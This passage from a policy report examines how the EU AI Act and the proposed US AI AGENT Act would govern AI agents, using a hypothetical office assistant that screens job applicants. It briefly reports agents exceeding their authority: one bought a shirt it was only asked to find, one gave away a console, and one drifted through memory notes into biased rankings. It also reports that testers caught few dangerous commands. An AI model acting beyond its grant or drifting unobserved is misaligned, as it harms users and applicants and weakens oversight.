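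AP2's signed mandates and receipts would give the card company better evidence of what the user approved and what the merchant sold. The specification does not cover how to decide the dispute. Card networks will have to write the rules for that, including who pays when an agent stays within its mandate but misunderstands its user.

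## The EU AI Act: rules that require behaviour to be foreseen

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. For the riskiest uses, it requires the company that sells an AI system to state beforehand what the system is for, work out what could go wrong, and show that it has kept the danger within acceptable limits. Lawmakers modelled these requirements on EU product safety law. This approach works better for a lift, whose manufacturer knows every floor it can stop at, than for an agent whose next step depends on what it has just read.

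In the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it at work. The Act covers providers anywhere in the world if they sell in the EU.

### Where the Act relies on prediction

Most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose falls within one of the areas listed in Annex III, which include education and employment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of intended purpose, "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". This includes the specific context and conditions of use described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

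The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. This means use outside the intended purpose that the provider could expect to result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

The requirements for high-risk systems rely on both predictions. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to keep doing so throughout the system's life. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check it against all the requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and security. For recruitment software, the provider does this assessment without an outside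 inspector.

The Act requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified after sale. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count, even if the system keeps learning from use. The provider therefore has good reason to predict how the system's behaviour will change after sale, as well as how it will behave at first.

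### An office assistant that starts screening job applicants

Suppose a software company sells an assistant "for all your office work", with access to email, calendars, files and the web. An office in Dublin buys it to order supplies. Six months later, the manager tells it to rank 300 applicants for a receptionist job.

The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not ordering paper. The manager can't avoid the high-risk classification by making the final choice herself. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as something the Act requires for high-risk systems, not as a factor in deciding whether a system is high-risk.

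The advertising largely determines who should have assessed the assistant for recruitment before the ranking began. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reasons that the user of a multi-purpose assistant defines its intended purpose by choosing how to use it, and so may take on the provider's obligations. The draft guidelines put more of the responsibility on the seller. If the seller's materials present the assistant as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the intended purpose. The slogan "for all your office work" would probably make the seller responsible. A line in the terms of service that rules out recruitment would not help a company whose advertisement shows the assistant sorting CVs.

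If the seller had clearly excluded recruitment everywhere, the office would have changed the assistant's intended purpose and would become the provider under Article 25. It would then have to assess a system it did not build. The seller would normally have to supply information and technical access, but Article 25 removes that duty if the seller clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The office would then have to explain how the assistant works, with very little help from the seller.

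The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

#### What the provider and the office would each have to state

If the company decided to sell the assistant for recruitment, it would have to write down roughly the following before the sale:

- The purpose, such as ranking written applications for office jobs against criteria that the employer has set.
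- The conditions of use, including the languages, the kinds of documents and the tools. The assistant might read one folder and write one ranking, with no access to email or the web.
- Foreseeable misuse, such as an employer who feeds it applicants' social media pages, or who rejects everyone below fiftieth place without reading their applications.
- How accurate the rankings are, and for which groups of applicants they are worse.
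- How a person can check a ranking and override it.
- What changes the company plans to make, and what the assistant will remember from one vacancy to the next.

The office has less to write than the provider, and it does not have to predict how the assistant will rank anyone. It must use the assistant only as the provider's instructions allow, and assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to overrule the assistant. It must also tell applicants that it is using the assistant and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

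It is easier to appoint an overseer than to get useful oversight. In an Anthropic study, professional testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. An unfair ranking is harder to spot than a command that deletes files.

### What the existing text already covers

The Act never defines "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that lawmakers deliberately left the term out because they chose to regulate AI systems regardless of architecture. They find that agents meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition mentions "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both an agent that asks permission before every action and one that never asks. It also mentions adaptiveness after deployment, which they read as including an agent that accumulates memories.

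In this analysis, an agent's obligations depend on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A recruitment agent is high-risk and a coding agent usually is not, even though most agents share one basic design. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company has separate obligations as the model's provider.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) agree in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems, but add that they are not necessarily high-risk. The Act's requirements for risk management and human oversight would not apply to an agent that buys paper, even though it can spend the office's money and commit the office to a year-long contract.

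### Where changing behaviour makes compliance doubtful

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act rests on three assumptions that fit agents badly: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear.

After Anthropic's agent lost money running an office shop, the company repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. But when the Wall Street Journal tried the system in its offices, the agent lost more than $1,000, ordering live fish and giving away a games console. A provider that had assessed the agent at Anthropic would have had a poor idea of its risks at the Journal, although its job was the same. The provider could have narrowed the stated conditions of use, but it would have had to know beforehand which differences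 between the offices mattered.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find that accuracy, consistency and robustness, the Act's main proxies for good performance, are poorly suited to agents. Robustness suits them best, but is hard to achieve in practice. The Act's oversight rules are also a poor fit, because people use agents largely to avoid supervising each step.

Nannini and colleagues are more confident that the Act's text can deal with agents, but they conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

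The rule on substantial modification helps to explain why. Imagine that the recruitment assistant changes in three ways during its first year:

1. The provider replaces the model.
2. The office connects the assistant to email so that it can send rejections.
3. The assistant stores a note that the manager liked two applicants from a local college, and begins to rank that college's graduates higher.

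The provider can date the first change and could have planned for it. The second is also easy to see, and if it is substantial, the office may become the provider. The third fits the definition poorly because nobody decided to make it. The note also looks harmless, as did many of the notes that altered agents' behaviour in experiments on memory. If the first assessment covered learning from notes about past applicants, the third change may be planned adaptation. Otherwise it could be a substantial modification that nobody noticed. A provider that can't trace the change can't tell which it is, or show a regulator that January's assessment still describes the assistant in April.

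No court has tested this reading of the law, and the conclusion covers only untraceable drift. A provider could avoid much of the problem by clearing the assistant's memory after each vacancy, though this would also erase useful corrections.

### Bounding a risk without foreseeing every act

Article 9 is about risks, and a company can limit a risk without predicting each act that might cause harm, even if nobody can foresee what an agent will do. Similarly, a car manufacturer knows a car's top speed and stopping distance without knowing where its customers will drive.

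Nannini and colleagues' advice to providers supports this reply. They recommend starting with a complete list of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A model can write a practically unlimited number of sentences, but an assistant that can only read one folder and write one ranking has two external actions. It can't email an applicant or delete a file, as long as software outside the model enforces the restriction.

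An inventory is much less useful for an agent with a web browser and a command line, because "run any program" is a single entry that covers almost everything. Nannini and colleagues note that a draft security standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk.

Even the assistant with two actions can do serious harm by ranking people unfairly. A provider can test it on thousands of applications and measure how often it rejects qualified people, overall and within each group, without predicting any single ranking. Providers can sometimes predict these rates, because average rates are easier to forecast than single acts.

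The average also has to stay stable, and a small deployer would struggle to check that. Suppose the provider states that the assistant wrongly rejects 5 percent of qualified applicants, and each month the office has someone reread the applications of 100 qualified people. The office should expect five wrong rejections, but it would see eight or more by chance in about 13 percent of months, so eight would be weak evidence that the assistant had changed. A provider that pooled results from 200 offices could detect a small shift much sooner, but it might miss one caused by notes in the assistant's memory at a single office.

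The reply works well for a narrow agent whose tools and memory the provider controls, but it does not work for an assistant "for all your office work", because the provider would have to bound the risks of nearly everything an office does.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The rules for recruitment systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amendment called the AI Omnibus, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the original deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

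| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Obligations for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus, and a transparency rule for some older systems that generate content |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
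| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

For now, the Dublin office can let its assistant rank applicants without a conformity assessment under the Act. It still has to comply with other laws, including the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions about people, which Nannini and colleagues point to. Some parts of the Act already apply. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The company behind the assistant's model has had obligations under the Act since August 2025. Providers must also make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, so the assistant should not pose as a human recruiter.

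A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. As of October 2026, only one of these standards had come out, on quality management. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, a think tank, which concluded that the standards under development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill in the US Congress, starts from the user. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026. It went to the Senate's commerce committee and has not become law.

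The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Fortune (2026) describes a very similar definition in the bill as introduced.

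The draft would give users a right to appoint such agents, and would require platforms to let the agents in on the same terms as the users themselves. In return, providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and their agents would have several duties that no contract could remove:

- An agent must not act in a way that is "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user".
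- It must keep real-time records of what it does for the user and show them to her on request.
- It may not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user has expressly and specifically agreed, and she can withdraw that agreement.

The FTC would also have to make rules that let users easily revoke an agent's authority and promptly notify the platform. This would fix a weakness of payment mandates, which can remain valid after a user has changed her mind.

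The bill might not have settled Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill envisages a separate access point for agents and does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does.

#### The product's purpose and the user's grant

The AI Act fixes a product's purpose in advance, while the bill would fix the authority its user has granted. For example, an American office manager hiring through a large job site might authorise her agent to read the applications for one vacancy until Friday, but not to message anyone. Under the bill, that grant would be documented, and she could withdraw it before Friday. But the agent's duties would be to her, so the bill would do little for an applicant whom the agent ranked unfairly. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and data would give that applicant more protection. However,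 an agent could meet all of those requirements and still do something the manager never wanted, such as reading the applications for a different vacancy.

The two laws differ more on printer paper, because the AI Act imposes few obligations on an agent that buys paper, whereas online shopping is one of the bill's main concerns. If the agent signs the twelve-month contract on a large marketplace, the bill's test is whether this conflicts with the manager's directions or reasonable expectations. Her directions don't mention contracts, and her reasonable expectations are about as hard to determine as implied authority. A documented scope would settle the matter only if it covered the length of the commitment.

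The records would help with some disputes. Fortune gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and is then charged for one. The agent's records could show that it bought the shirt, and the documented grant could show that it had permission only to search.

Neither record determines who pays for a loss. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill has no rule for when an agent can legally bind its user, or for how to divide a loss between the user, the seller, the platform and the provider. In the firm's example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The June draft would only set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes. The draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it, so California's AB 316, which stops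 companies from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, would probably still apply.
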